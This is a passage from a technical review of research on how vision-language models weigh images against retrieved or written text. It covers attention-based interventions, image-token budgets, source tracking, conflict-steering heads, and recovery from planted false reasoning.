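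BAIR then restores sharpness. It standardizes the image scores and multiplies each standardized score $z$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. This keeps most of a high score (2 becomes 1.76) and pushes a low one towards zero (−2 becomes −0.24). Finally, it uses bisection to find a common factor that brings the sharpness to the target, and multiplies all the results by it.

To restore the mass, BAIR adds the same constant to every image score:

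$$\alpha = \ln\frac{M^*}{1-M^*} + \ln\sum_{j} e^{t_j} - \ln\sum_{i} e^{v_i}$$

Here $M^*$ is the target mass, and $t_j$ and $v_i$ are the text and image scores. Suppose the target is 0.20 and the exponentials sum to 90 for the text and 10 for the image, so the current mass is 0.10. Then α ≈ −1.39 + 4.50 − 2.30 = 0.81. Adding 0.81 to each image score multiplies the image sum by 2.25, to 22.5, which raises the mass to 22.5/(22.5 + 90) = 0.20. The sharpness stays the same because every image score rises by the same amount.

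BAIR's setting $\alpha_v$ controls how far the scores move from their original values toward the corrected ones. Moving them halfway worked best for MedGemma.

Finally, BAIR reduces attention to the beginning and end of the text. If the last 20% of text tokens have a higher average score than the text as a whole, BAIR subtracts a penalty from token scores that grows towards the end. If the difference is 1.5, the last token loses 1.5, a token three-quarters of the way through loses 0.375, and tokens in the first half lose nothing. The same rule applies in reverse to the beginning. Because the penalty depends on position, not content, it also reduces attention to a correct document that happens to come last.

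| Model | Accuracy, documents → BAIR | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 66.3% → 68.3% | 13.6% → 8.4% | 28.0% → 24.3% |
| CheXagent-8B | 64.6% → 66.2% | 10.4% → 6.0% | 15.9% → 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.3% → 88.6% | 5.4% → 4.6% | 26.6% → 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 90.9% → 91.0% | 2.6% → 2.5% | 31.1% → 31.0% |
| SkySenseGPT-7B | 65.7% → 66.3% | 24.8% → 23.6% | 44.7% → 44.0% |
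| EarthDial | 91.3% → 91.7% | 6.5% → 5.9% | 60.8% → 59.7% |

BAIR improved accuracy in all six models, but in five of them the documents corrected fewer wrong answers than they did without BAIR. Both models tested on satellite images still did worse with BAIR than without any documents. The accuracy gains are also net of new errors. SkySenseGPT's published rates imply that, per 1,000 images, BAIR restored about 42 of the 171 correct answers that the documents had made wrong, but made about 35 others wrong that had been correct both with and without documents.

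Simpler methods sometimes did better than BAIR. Telling the model to trust the image over the text gave 66.6% accuracy for SkySenseGPT and 92.5% for EarthDial, slightly higher than BAIR. Compressing the documents with an existing tool, LongLLMLingua, gave 70.0% and 94.4%, which is also better than using no documents. In MedGemma, however, both methods were less accurate than ordinary retrieval.

BAIR's gains are some evidence that attention affects these answers. They do not make mass and sharpness better monitors, because BAIR moves both toward their targets whether or not the answer is correct.

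### MAD-RAG: asking the question twice

*When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on questions that need both a picture and outside knowledge. Adding relevant text reduced the share of attention on the image by 12% to 41%, depending on the model, and shifted the remaining image attention away from the regions relevant to the question. Before comparing regions, the researchers removed "sink" tokens, which receive a lot of attention but carry little relevant content.

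In their standard prompt, the image comes first, then the question, then the documents, so the question's hidden states cannot reflect the documents. Their method, MAD-RAG, puts a second copy of the question after the documents. At each layer, it then mixes the second copy's attention with the first copy's attention to the image:

$$\hat{A}_2 = \alpha A_1^{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha) A_2$$

Suppose the first copy puts a weight of 0.6 on the needle and none on the manual, while the second puts 0.1 on the needle and 0.7 on the manual. Mixing them with the default α of 0.5 gives the needle and the manual 0.35 each.

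MAD-RAG raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 70.2% on OK-VQA, from 53.9% to 63.1% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 44.0% to 50.2% on InfoSeek. It corrected 75%, 70% and 44%, respectively, of the answers that the retrieved documents had made wrong. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were smaller, between 1.1 and 2.7 points. In Jung and Wang's tests, MAD-RAG improved MedGemma by 1.7 points but changed the other five models by less than half a point.

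Repeating the question without mixing attention raised LLaVA's accuracy on OK-VQA to 69.7%, accounting for 4.2 of the 4.8 points gained. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repetition alone had almost no effect, and mixing added about one point.

Zhao and colleagues also examined questions that the model answered correctly with ordinary retrieval but got wrong with MAD-RAG. On these questions, the model had often attended to irrelevant parts of the image when it had no documents, and MAD-RAG restored that pattern. The retrieved document was enough to answer the question, and in their examples the model still answered correctly after they removed the image. They report that MAD-RAG corrects far more answers than it makes wrong. But a system that always strengthens attention to the image will do worse whenever the model attends to the wrong part of the image and the text is right.

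Results from ALFAR, a rival method, make the attention explanation less certain. ALFAR assumes the opposite problem, that models attend too much to the image, and shifts attention towards the text. On InfoSeek with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary retrieval scored 45.7%, ALFAR 48.1% and MAD-RAG 48.4%. ALFAR also adjusts the output probabilities, which may account for its gain. Still, if methods that shift attention in opposite directions can both help, a low visual mass is not enough to identify what went wrong.

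### MODE-RAG: deciding when to intervene

Interventions can spoil correct answers, so it would be better to intervene only when necessary. *MODE-RAG* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this for questions about videos. A gate estimates the risk of an error, lets low-risk questions through, and sends the rest to five agents that list visible facts, discard conflicting text, check causal claims, write the answer and keep the format valid.

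Wei and colleagues describe the gate as using both attention states and variational free energy, but they give a formula only for the latter:

$$F = \sum_j q_j\left(-f_j + \tau \ln q_j\right)$$

Here $f_j$ is the model's output score for token $j$, $q_j$ is a probability for that token, and τ is a temperature. The gate intervenes if the average $F$ is above a threshold. This test uses only the model's outputs, and Wei and colleagues do not specify how the attention states enter the decision.

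Free energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. If $q$ is the model's own output distribution and τ is 1, the formula reduces to $-\ln \sum_j e^{f_j}$. With two tokens, $F$ is −5.02 for scores of 5 and 1, and −5.69 for scores of 5 and 5. The gate would therefore rate the second case as safer, even though both tokens are equally likely.

MODE-RAG raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 4.40 to 5.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.21 for Self-RAG, an existing method. The average time per question rose from 18.5 to 26.2 seconds. MODE-RAG scored lower than Woodpecker, another method, on questions with misleading causal claims (4.52 against 5.24), partly because it declined to answer more often.

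We can learn little about the gate from these results. Wei and colleagues built their benchmark from the 500 videos with the highest free energy and the 500 with the lowest, leaving out the middle, where a threshold is hardest to set. They also did not test the gate without the agents, or report how often it missed errors or interfered with correct answers. Jung and Wang's result suggests that overall attention to the image would be a poor basis for such a gate.

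### Too few image tokens

Some evidence goes unused because the model cannot read it, and changes to attention may be unable to fix that. Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) argue in *Loud and Clear* that many systems give the model too few image tokens to read a retrieved page. In the model they used, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each image token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a scanned A4 manual page of 2,480 by 3,508 pixels would need about 8,500 tokens at full size. With a budget of 1,000, the system has to shrink the page to about a third of its width and height, and digits that were 30 pixels tall end up about 10 pixels tall.

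Jo and colleagues gave the model the correct pages for 1,623 questions about scientific documents (SciEGQA) and varied only the image-token budget per question. Accuracy rose from 65.7% with 1,000 tokens to 81.0% with 32,000. Five earlier systems would supply about 700 to 2,700 tokens on average if adapted to the same image processor, although these figures do not measure how well those systems worked with their own models.

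They also tested different ways of spending a larger budget, on SciEGQA and on a second collection of documents, ViDoRe-v3.

| Input | Image tokens | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages at low resolution | 1,000 | 65.7% | 42.5% |
| Pages plus blank pages | 16,000 | 69.0% | 43.6% |
| Pages repeated | 16,000 | 71.5% | 44.8% |
| Low-resolution pages, enlarged | 16,000 | 78.3% | 51.2% |
| Pages at higher resolution | 16,000 | 80.0% | 55.2% |

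Enlarging a low-resolution page produced 12.6 of the 14.2 points gained on SciEGQA, although it cannot restore lost detail. The model had therefore failed to use information that was already in the small image, perhaps because each token covered too much print. More image tokens may also attract more attention in total, which would partly support the attention explanation. But repeating the pages also adds tokens, and it helped less than half as much as enlarging them. Jo and colleagues did not measure attention or try to change it.

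No change to attention can recover digits that disappeared when the system shrank the page. If the digits survived but the vision encoder did not represent them separately, stronger attention to their tokens is unlikely to help much either. A monitor could miss these failures because attention mass and sharpness might look normal while the assistant misreads the limit in the manual. A probe on the image tokens would help distinguish lost evidence from unused evidence. If the probe can recover the "6" but the model gives another number, the model received the evidence but did not use it. If the probe fails at low resolution and succeeds at high resolution, the problem is probably the budget.

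Extra text can also help the model read a page. With the page images unchanged at 16,000 tokens, adding machine-read text from the relevant regions raised accuracy on SciEGQA from 80.0% to 82.1%. In a test with real retrieval, Jo and colleagues' full system, which combines larger pages with such text, raised accuracy on SciEGQA from 69.2% to 78.1%. It corrected 223 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. At the smallest budget, however, the added text left less room for page images. The average number of image tokens fell from about 3,800 to 1,480, and accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 65.9%.

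## Which source wins when image and text disagree

Retrieved text can also contradict the image. Suppose the gauge photo shows 8 bar, but the search returns a service note listing the current reading as 5 bar. Whichever number the pump assistant reports, its operator would want to know which source it came from. The model can only use the right source if it distinguishes the reading in the photo from the one in the note.

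### Telling the sources apart

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, use the term source-modality monitoring for a model's ability to track which input a piece of information came from. They gave 11 VLMs photos with captions that described a different scene, and asked each model what was in the image or what the caption said. A language model judged whether each response described the image, the caption or neither.

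Their measure, selectivity, ignores the responses that describe neither:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{asked}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{asked}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

If 80 of 100 responses describe the source the question asks about, 10 describe the other source and 10 describe neither, the selectivity is 70/90, or about 0.78. A score of 1 means the model always uses the requested source, and −1 means it always uses the wrong one. A model that always recites the caption scores 1 on caption questions and −1 on image questions, which averages to 0.

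Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. Models that place special marker tokens before and after the image generally did better than models without them.

To test how much these markers matter, Hua and colleagues removed them, along with the word "Caption:" before the caption, in the best model from each of three families. In another test, they swapped the markers, so that the image carried the caption's label and vice versa. If a model relied only on markers, its selectivity would fall to 0 when they were removed and to −1 when they were swapped. Overall selectivity fell, but it stayed well above zero in both tests.

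That average combines very different results for the two kinds of question. The models still answered image questions accurately, but on caption questions their selectivity fell to about zero. They described the photo roughly as often as the caption, and InternVL3-14B described the photo more often. This is probably because image tokens are recognisable as an image without a label, whereas a caption is one piece of text among several. The effect of the question's wording fits this explanation. Changing the markers made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B when Hua and colleagues called the caption "text", but the model depended heavily on the label when they called it a "document". This matters for RAG, where the prompt may contain several documents besides the question and the instructions.

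A probe that separates image tokens from caption tokens does not show which source an answer came from. Hua and colleagues trained one that was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 49% when they shuffled the labels. But it reads the vectors as they enter the language model, before the tokens exchange any information. Removing the markers doesn't change those vectors, so the probe would remain almost perfect in the condition where caption retrieval falls to chance. It also classifies input tokens rather than the answer. If the assistant writes "5 bar", those are text tokens whether the number came from the note or from a misread photo.

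Hua and colleagues used activation patching to study how the markers work. They saved the hidden states of the image and caption tokens from a normal run and copied them into a run without markers. Selectivity on caption questions rose from about zero to about 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so part of the label's information had spread into the caption's own tokens.

They also trained pairs of vectors to make the models answer from the wrong source. Adding these at the markers in early and middle layers pushed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity close to −1, but the answers became ungrammatical ("A of food on table"). Vectors added at the first or last token of the prompt also caused many source errors in two of the three models. Intervening at the markers is effective, but like other steering, it does not show how errors arise in ordinary runs.

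### Heads that accept a false premise

The conflicting text can also come from the user. A question might take for granted that a technician in a photo is holding a hammer, when it is really a wrench. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for the attention heads that lead a model to accept such a premise. They measured the model's preference for the false answer $y_h$ over the true answer $y_f$:

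$$\mathcal{L} = \ln p(y_h) - \ln p(y_f)$$

They then ran the same photo with a neutral question, such as what the technician is holding, and copied one head's output from that run into the run with the false premise. A head's score is the average drop in $\mathcal{L}$. If the probabilities of "hammer" and "wrench" are 0.6 and 0.3 before patching and 0.5 and 0.4 afterwards, $\mathcal{L}$ falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the head scores 0.47. A positive score means the head's unpatched output pushes the model towards the false premise, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it.

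Jiang and colleagues scored every attention head in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 examples. The driving heads' scores added up to 1.5 times those of the resisting heads. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads making up 27% of the resisting total, compared with 14% of the driving total for the top five driving heads.

These scores come from changing one head at a time and measuring the probability of one token. To check them, Jiang and colleagues switched off whole groups of heads while the models wrote answers to 500 new examples. The models accepted fewer false premises without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Switching off the same number of random heads had little effect, which is good evidence that the scores identified the right heads. The researchers had selected the driving heads using only premises about objects,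 but these heads also mattered for premises about attributes and relations. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, switching them off reduced the acceptance of false attributes from 65% to 33%.

MACI switches off the driving heads only when it detects a conflict. To detect one, it averages the outputs of 40 resisting heads at the last prompt token and passes the result to a probe. If the probe's estimate exceeds a threshold, MACI sets the outputs of the 30 to 64 strongest driving heads to zero. The probe had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95 on premises about objects.

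| Model | False premises accepted, before → after | Neutral questions correct | Answer quality (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% | 2.96 → 2.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% | 2.94 → 2.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% | 2.70 → 2.63 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% | 2.67 → 2.47 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% | 2.52 → 2.44 |

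MACI lowered scores on neutral questions least in the two Qwen models, where it also helped least. The size of the drop depends on which language model judges the answers. With a different judge, LLaVA-7B lost only 1.5 points on neutral questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost 2.2.

The quality rating in the last column, however, did not rise in any model. Jiang and colleagues counted whether an answer followed the false premise, not whether it was correct, so a model could improve on their count by replacing "hammer" with another wrong answer, such as "screwdriver".

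It is also unclear what the probe detects. The loaded and neutral questions in each pair come with the same photo, so the probe might use only the words, like some of the safety probes described earlier. Pairing each loaded question with a second photo in which its premise is true would test this, because a probe that detects conflict between photo and question should not flag those pairs. MACI also reduced acceptance of false premises on a second benchmark, by 7.9 points on average, but that result includes only conflicting cases, so it can't show whether the probe uses the photo.

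### Where the instruction takes effect

Sometimes the prompt states which source to use. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models follow such instructions, using 2,000 cases in which the text and the image supported different answers. Its main tool, attention knockout, prevents one group of tokens from attending to another within a few neighbouring layers.

Blocking the generated tokens from attending directly to the image or text had little effect. Blocking the instruction's tokens from doing so made the models much less likely to follow the instruction. The same block had little effect on a nearby instruction to answer in a single word, so position alone does not explain the result. In a captioning task with misleading text, blocking the instruction's tokens from attending to the image reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's METEOR score, which measures overlap with human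 captions, from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the generated tokens from attending to the image left the score at 20.0.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the instruction's tokens. When the model went on to obey, the instructed answer outscored the competing one only about half the time in early layers, but over 95% of the time in deep layers. The higher-scoring answer at those tokens in deep layers also matched the choice at the generated tokens more than 90% of the time, even when the model disobeyed.

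This is close to what a monitor needs, because it indicates which source is winning before the model writes its answer. However, the method requires both candidate answers in advance, with up to ten synonyms for each. For the pump, someone would first have to extract "8 bar" from the photo and "5 bar" from the note. A system that could do this reliably could report the disagreement directly.

Zhang and colleagues identified the responsible attention heads by adding each head's output to the hidden state at the instruction and measuring how much this favoured the instructed answer over the other. Blocking the top 40 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 5% of the total, made the model follow the text about 60 percentage points less often. Amplifying the top 30 made it follow the instruction in up to about 60% of the cases where it had previously failed to.

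Zhang and colleagues blocked heads only in successful cases and amplified them only in failures, so the rates in these tests started at 100% and 0%. Any disturbance could only lower the first rate and raise the second, which makes the control with random heads essential. Random heads had much smaller effects in both tests.

Blocking 30 heads had little effect on ordinary answers. Accuracy went from 63.1% to 63.3% on questions about text in photos, from 68.3% to 66.9% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and from 66.4% to 65.3% on general instructions. However, an operator would want to amplify these heads, because blocking them makes the model worse at choosing its source. The researchers did not run the same general tests with amplification, but they found that multiplying the heads' outputs by 18 reduced the rate of following instructions to nearly zero.

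### Steering towards a chosen source

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, looked for heads that could push an answer in either direction. They ran each question with both sources, with the image alone and with the text alone, and measured the margin between the image's answer $y^v$ and the text's answer $y^t$:

$$\Delta = \ln p(y^v) - \ln p(y^t)$$

For each head, they copied its output at the last prompt token from the image-only run into the run with both sources and recorded how much $\Delta$ rose. They then did the same with the text-only run and recorded how much $\Delta$ fell. The head's score is the smaller of the two effects, or zero if either is in the wrong direction. For example, a head that raises $\Delta$ by 0.8 in the first test and lowers it by 0.3 in the second scores 0.3, while a head that raises $\Delta$ by 1.5 in both tests scores zero.

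The method averages these scores over just ten examples and keeps the top 30 heads. To steer towards the image, it adds a number to these heads' attention scores for image tokens and subtracts it from their scores for the text. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the image and the percentage that matched the text on MC², the benchmark that supplied the ten examples.

| Model | No steering, image / text | Steered to image | Steered to text | Image alone |
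|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 / 42.2 | 79.5 / 5.3 | 1.3 / 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 / 55.3 | 59.8 / 16.0 | 4.7 / 80.6 | 84.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 / 54.6 | 61.0 / 25.7 | 3.4 / 84.5 | 86.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 / 56.8 | 51.7 / 24.3 | 1.9 / 86.0 | 82.5 |

These effects are large, especially towards the text, and steering the same heads also worked on three other benchmarks. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to answer from the image raised its share of image answers to only 61.1%. But deleting the text worked better than steering in all four models, by 6 to 31 points, so an operator who already knows that only the image counts has little reason to steer.

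The choice of heads mattered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, steering 30 random heads towards the image gave 47.5% image answers, almost the same as no steering. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones gave 54.8%, so a small part of the effect comes from the choice of layers. Steering every head gave 77.1%, slightly less than steering the best 30.

The intervention's default strength is 30, and adding 30 to an attention score multiplies its exponential by about ten trillion. This effectively hides the other source from the highest-scoring heads, although the remaining heads can still read it.

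Steering is therefore most useful if it keeps the benefits of having both sources. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the text to agree with the image, unsteered Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5% of questions correctly, 9 points more than with the image alone. An adaptive version of steering compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers harder when they differ. It retained most of the advantage of having both sources when they agreed, but it needs two extra runs per question.

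Its detector correctly classified 83% of conflicting inputs and 74% of agreeing ones. If 50 of 1,000 real inputs contained a conflict, it would flag about 42 of them, along with 247 of the 950 agreeing inputs. Steering when the sources agree does not necessarily make the answer wrong, since both support it, but it may lose some of the benefit of combining them. Pan and colleagues tested steering only on the modified benchmark, so its effect on unrelated tasks is unknown.

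All three studies of conflict heads include Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, but none compares its heads with those found in another study. The lists may well differ, because Pan and colleagues kept only heads that worked in both directions, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that only five of the top 40 heads for following text were also in the top 40 for following images. A list of "conflict heads" may therefore depend as much on the selection method as on the model.

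### Separating image and text within a head

A single attention head can copy from the image and the text at once, so Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each head's output into the part copied from image positions and the part copied from text positions in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*. They define each part's effect as the change in the model's preference for its current answer when that part is removed. They estimate this change from a gradient because removing every part separately would take too long.

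The image part may make the word the model is about to write less likely, while the text part makes it more likely. In the heads where the two parts have these opposite effects and the text part has the most influence, the method reduces only the text part.

The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, with no drop in the share of real objects mentioned. The model's total score on MME, a general test of visual abilities, rose from 1,640 to 1,897. Generation took 2.3 times as long per step.

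However, "text part" means anything copied from a text position, and Zhang and colleagues found that image information reaches the answer largely through the instruction's tokens. Some of what the method turns down may therefore have come from the image. The good average results suggest that this is not a serious problem on these benchmarks, but the split does not reliably show where the information originated.

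### The same passage as text and as an image

A manual page can reach the assistant either as typed text or as a scan, and one would hope that this makes no difference to the answer. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this on 13 models. They first found questions that each model consistently answered from memory. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same words. If $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model adopts the passage's answer in each format, the gap is

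$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43 on ConflictQA, one of the two datasets, so it was 2.5 times as likely to accept the image version of a passage as the text version. LLaVA-vicuna-7B had a gap of −34 on the other dataset, NQ-Swap, so it accepted the image version about half as often as the text version. For most models, the gap was less than 10 in either direction.

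The differences were much larger when Lee and colleagues supplied two passages, one as text and one as an image, that contradicted both each other and the model's memory. On ConflictQA, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed one of the passages, it chose the image about 16% of the time if the image came first and 87% if it came last. Reversing the order changed the preferred format in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. A researcher who tests only one order could easily mistake a preference for the latest source for a preference for text or images.

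Order also complicates steering. Lee and colleagues used a steering vector to push Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards text, which shifted its preference without making it more consistent. When the image came last, steering reduced the model's preference for the image from a gap of 78 to 60. But the model already preferred the text when the text came last, and steering widened that gap from −39 to −87.

Lee and colleagues tested whether format matters in retrieval, using 170 questions and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. They gave models the passage that answered each question, either alone or with nine irrelevant ones, and changed only the format of the useful passage. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer. Models often overlook a passage in the middle of a long input, but presenting the useful passage as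 an image reduced this problem. When that passage was in the middle, using an image instead of text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points.

The nine irrelevant passages were always text, so the useful one may have helped because it stood out as the only image. A real system doesn't know in advance which passage is useful, so converting all ten would be a fairer test. The result doesn't show that developers should turn their documents into images.

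Some of the format effect comes from how images are preprocessed, before the language model receives anything. Lee and colleagues cut images into tiles for Qwen2.5-VL, as LLaVA does, and left the model's weights unchanged. Its gap on a subset of NQ-Swap moved from 10 to −37. A software update that changes how a system resizes images could therefore change which source it follows, and a probe monitoring the system would need to be recalibrated afterwards.

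### What constructed conflicts leave out

In most of these tests, the two sources give different answers. The pump assistant's original task differs because it needs both the gauge reading in the photo and the limit printed in the manual. Steering the assistant entirely towards one source could make it ignore the information it needs from the other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their examples in which the sources agree do not test questions that require different evidence from each source.

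Conflicts can also be partial. The service note might contain the wrong pressure but a correct warning that the gauge sticks. A good answer would use only the warning, but a method that raises or lowers attention to the whole note cannot separate the two. Pan and colleagues leave this case to future work too.

The image should not always win. Jiang and colleagues treat the image as the truth, which suits questions with false premises, but a photo may be old, blurred or of the wrong object. Cheng and colleagues warn that suppressing text can make a model too cautious when the image is weak and prior knowledge would help. MAD-RAG likewise turned some answers that the text had made correct into wrong ones.

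Without steering, how legible the image is affects which source wins, but not always in proportion. When Pan and colleagues blurred the images given to Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of questions it could answer from the image alone fell from 85% to 65%. With conflicting text present, the share of questions where it gave the image's answer fell from 47% to 3%. So in many cases the model could still read the blurred image but followed the text. Whether this is a mistake depends on which source deserves more trust, which can't be determined from the hidden states or attention heads. Someone has to specify it for the task, for example by stating that a live gauge reading overrides a written note unless the gauge is known to be faulty. Similar choices arise when sound contradicts the picture.

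A more realistic test would add the service note to the photo and manual page, and again change one fact at a time. If the note says the gauge sticks, moving the needle in the photo should affect the answer much less, but changing the printed limit should affect it either way. A monitor that reports only "image" or "text" as the winner could not describe the correct behaviour, because the right answer depends on all three sources.

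## When a model trusts its written reasoning over the image

A reasoning VLM writes a chain of thought before it answers, and every later step can draw on that text. The text is therefore another source that can contradict the image. If the pump assistant starts its reasoning with "The gauge reads 5 bar" when the photo shows 8 bar, it can base the rest on either the sentence or the photo. Ideally, it would check the sentence against the photo.

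### Planting a false statement

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested this by writing the first sentence of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. They used ten open-weight reasoning VLMs with 7 to 35 billion parameters and 3,000 questions. A third of the questions were about the colour, material or state of something in a photo, a third were about charts, and the rest were maths problems shown only as an image of a printed page. For a photo of a tennis player in black shorts, the false first sentence was "The tennis player's shorts are blue." The photo stayed in the input throughout.

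Any inserted sentence might disrupt the model, so the researchers used two controls, a neutral sentence ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question") and a true version of the false statement. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with the true one, which left 555 to 979 of the 1,000 questions in each task, depending on the model. Errors on these questions are unlikely to come from an inability to see the relevant detail in the image.

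On the photo questions, the models still answered 94.3% correctly after the neutral sentence, but only 49.8% after the false one. In 46.0% of cases, they accepted the false sentence and gave the answer it implied. Correct answers after a false sentence were more common on charts (69.1%) and maths (77.6%).

Average recovery was 47.5% even when a model had originally given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.99, so uncertainty about the photo does not explain the failures.

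Lyu and colleagues then replaced each image with text containing the same fact: a description of the scene for photos, a data table for charts, and the original problem for maths. The table shows the percentage of recoveries from the image and from the text, on questions that each model could answer from either.

| Model | Photos, image → text | Charts, image → text | Maths, image → text |
|---|---|---|---|
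| Gemma-4-26B | 85 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65 → 96 | 81 → 93 | 92 → 91 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59 → 52 | 79 → 70 | 83 → 88 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58 → 92 | 80 → 85 | 76 → 85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 58 → 97 | 88 → 95 | 69 → 99 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54 → 83 | 74 → 94 | 93 → 92 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46 → 93 | 58 → 79 | 71 → 76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 → 95 | 57 → 96 | 85 → 93 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20 → 88 | 42 → 35 | 63 → 67 |
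| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16 → 61 | 36 → 41 | 51 → 77 |
| Average | 50 → 86 | 69 → 79 | 78 → 87 |

So the models can often correct a false opening sentence, but they do so much less reliably on photos. The comparison slightly favours text, because in 110 of a sample of 500 scene descriptions, the researchers had added a clause stating the relevant detail where the description had left it out. The average gap was 49 points for those 110 and a still large 31 points for the rest. The models may do better on charts and maths because a wrong number contradicts the printed evidence or produces an odd result, whereas in a photo blue shorts are as plausible as black ones.

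The wording of the falsehood also matters. Starting it with "Looking at the image" usually made recovery less likely. On maths, Qwen3.5-9B's recovery dropped from 88% to 52%. Moving the falsehood into the user's prompt had opposite effects on different models. On photos, Kimi-VL's recovery rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma's fell from 84% to 37%. A model's resistance to false premises in a question is therefore a poor guide to how it treats its own reasoning.

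These rates do not show how often a model's written reasoning misleads it in practice. A model is most likely to misread a photo that is hard to read, and rereading it may not help.

### Attention and probes after a false statement

Lyu and colleagues' results give only limited support to the idea that the false sentence makes the model stop attending to the image. They measured attention to the image in four models on three tasks, over the first 100 tokens after the sentence, and compared responses that recovered with responses that adopted the falsehood. Nine of the 12 comparisons showed no clear difference. In the other three, the recovered responses had 30% to 36% more attention on the image.

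For 159 photo questions, they also measured the ratio of attention density inside a box around the relevant object to attention density elsewhere in the image. In MiMo-VL-7B, the ratio was 3.8 in recovered responses and 3.9 in adopted ones. In InternVL3.5-8B, it was 3.1 in recovered responses and 1.5 in adopted ones. Both models still attended to the object when they adopted the falsehood, but InternVL did so much less.

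If the shorts cover 10% of the photo, a density of 3.1 gives them about 26% of the image's attention, and a density of 1.5 gives them about 14%. InternVL's adopted responses also had about a quarter less attention on photos overall, so the shorts would get about 40% as much attention as in recovered responses. Lyu and colleagues conclude that lost attention does not explain adoption. That conclusion fits MiMo well, but lost attention may be part of the explanation in InternVL.

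At the last token of the inserted sentence, linear probes distinguished true statements from false ones with 74% to 83% accuracy in these two models. This doesn't by itself show that the models had detected the error, because the false sentences mostly used the colour blue and a probe could get part of its score from the wording alone. A classifier given only the sentence would show how much of the score the wording could explain.

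In a harder test, a probe was used to identify the correct answer among ten options after a false statement. A simple predictor given only the false answer was right 29% of the time. The probe reached 40% and 42% at two layers of MiMo, but its advantage shrank to about 5 points on responses that adopted the false statement. In InternVL it reached 34% and 33%, which Lyu and colleagues consider no better than the simple predictor. The correct answer was therefore only weakly decodable at that token, though it may have been easier to decode elsewhere, such as at the image tokens.

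They also used the logit lens to compare the model's scores for the correct and false answers. At the end of the inserted sentence, the difference between the scores did not predict whether the model would later recover or adopt the false answer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. Over the next 32 tokens, the difference did separate the two outcomes, at every layer tested in InternVL but only near the output in MiMo. A monitor based on this signal would give little advance warning and would need both candidate answers beforehand.

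The written reasoning gives little warning either. Two language models labelled 3,000 responses. Of the responses that adopted the false sentence, only 2% or 7%, depending on the labeller, noted a conflict with the image. More than half of the responses that recovered never mentioned the false sentence, so a missing correction does not show that the model followed it.

### Attention steering, prompting and fine-tuning

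Strengthening attention to the image hardly helped. Lyu and colleagues tried doubling the attention scores of image tokens and also tried a method that raises them adaptively. Recovery in InternVL and MiMo changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence worked better on photos, where it raised recovery in all ten models by 2 to 15 points. On charts, it raised ERNIE's recovery by 30 points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 15. The added sentence also did harm when the inserted statement was true, with Qwen3.6-35B keeping only 80% of its correct chart answers.

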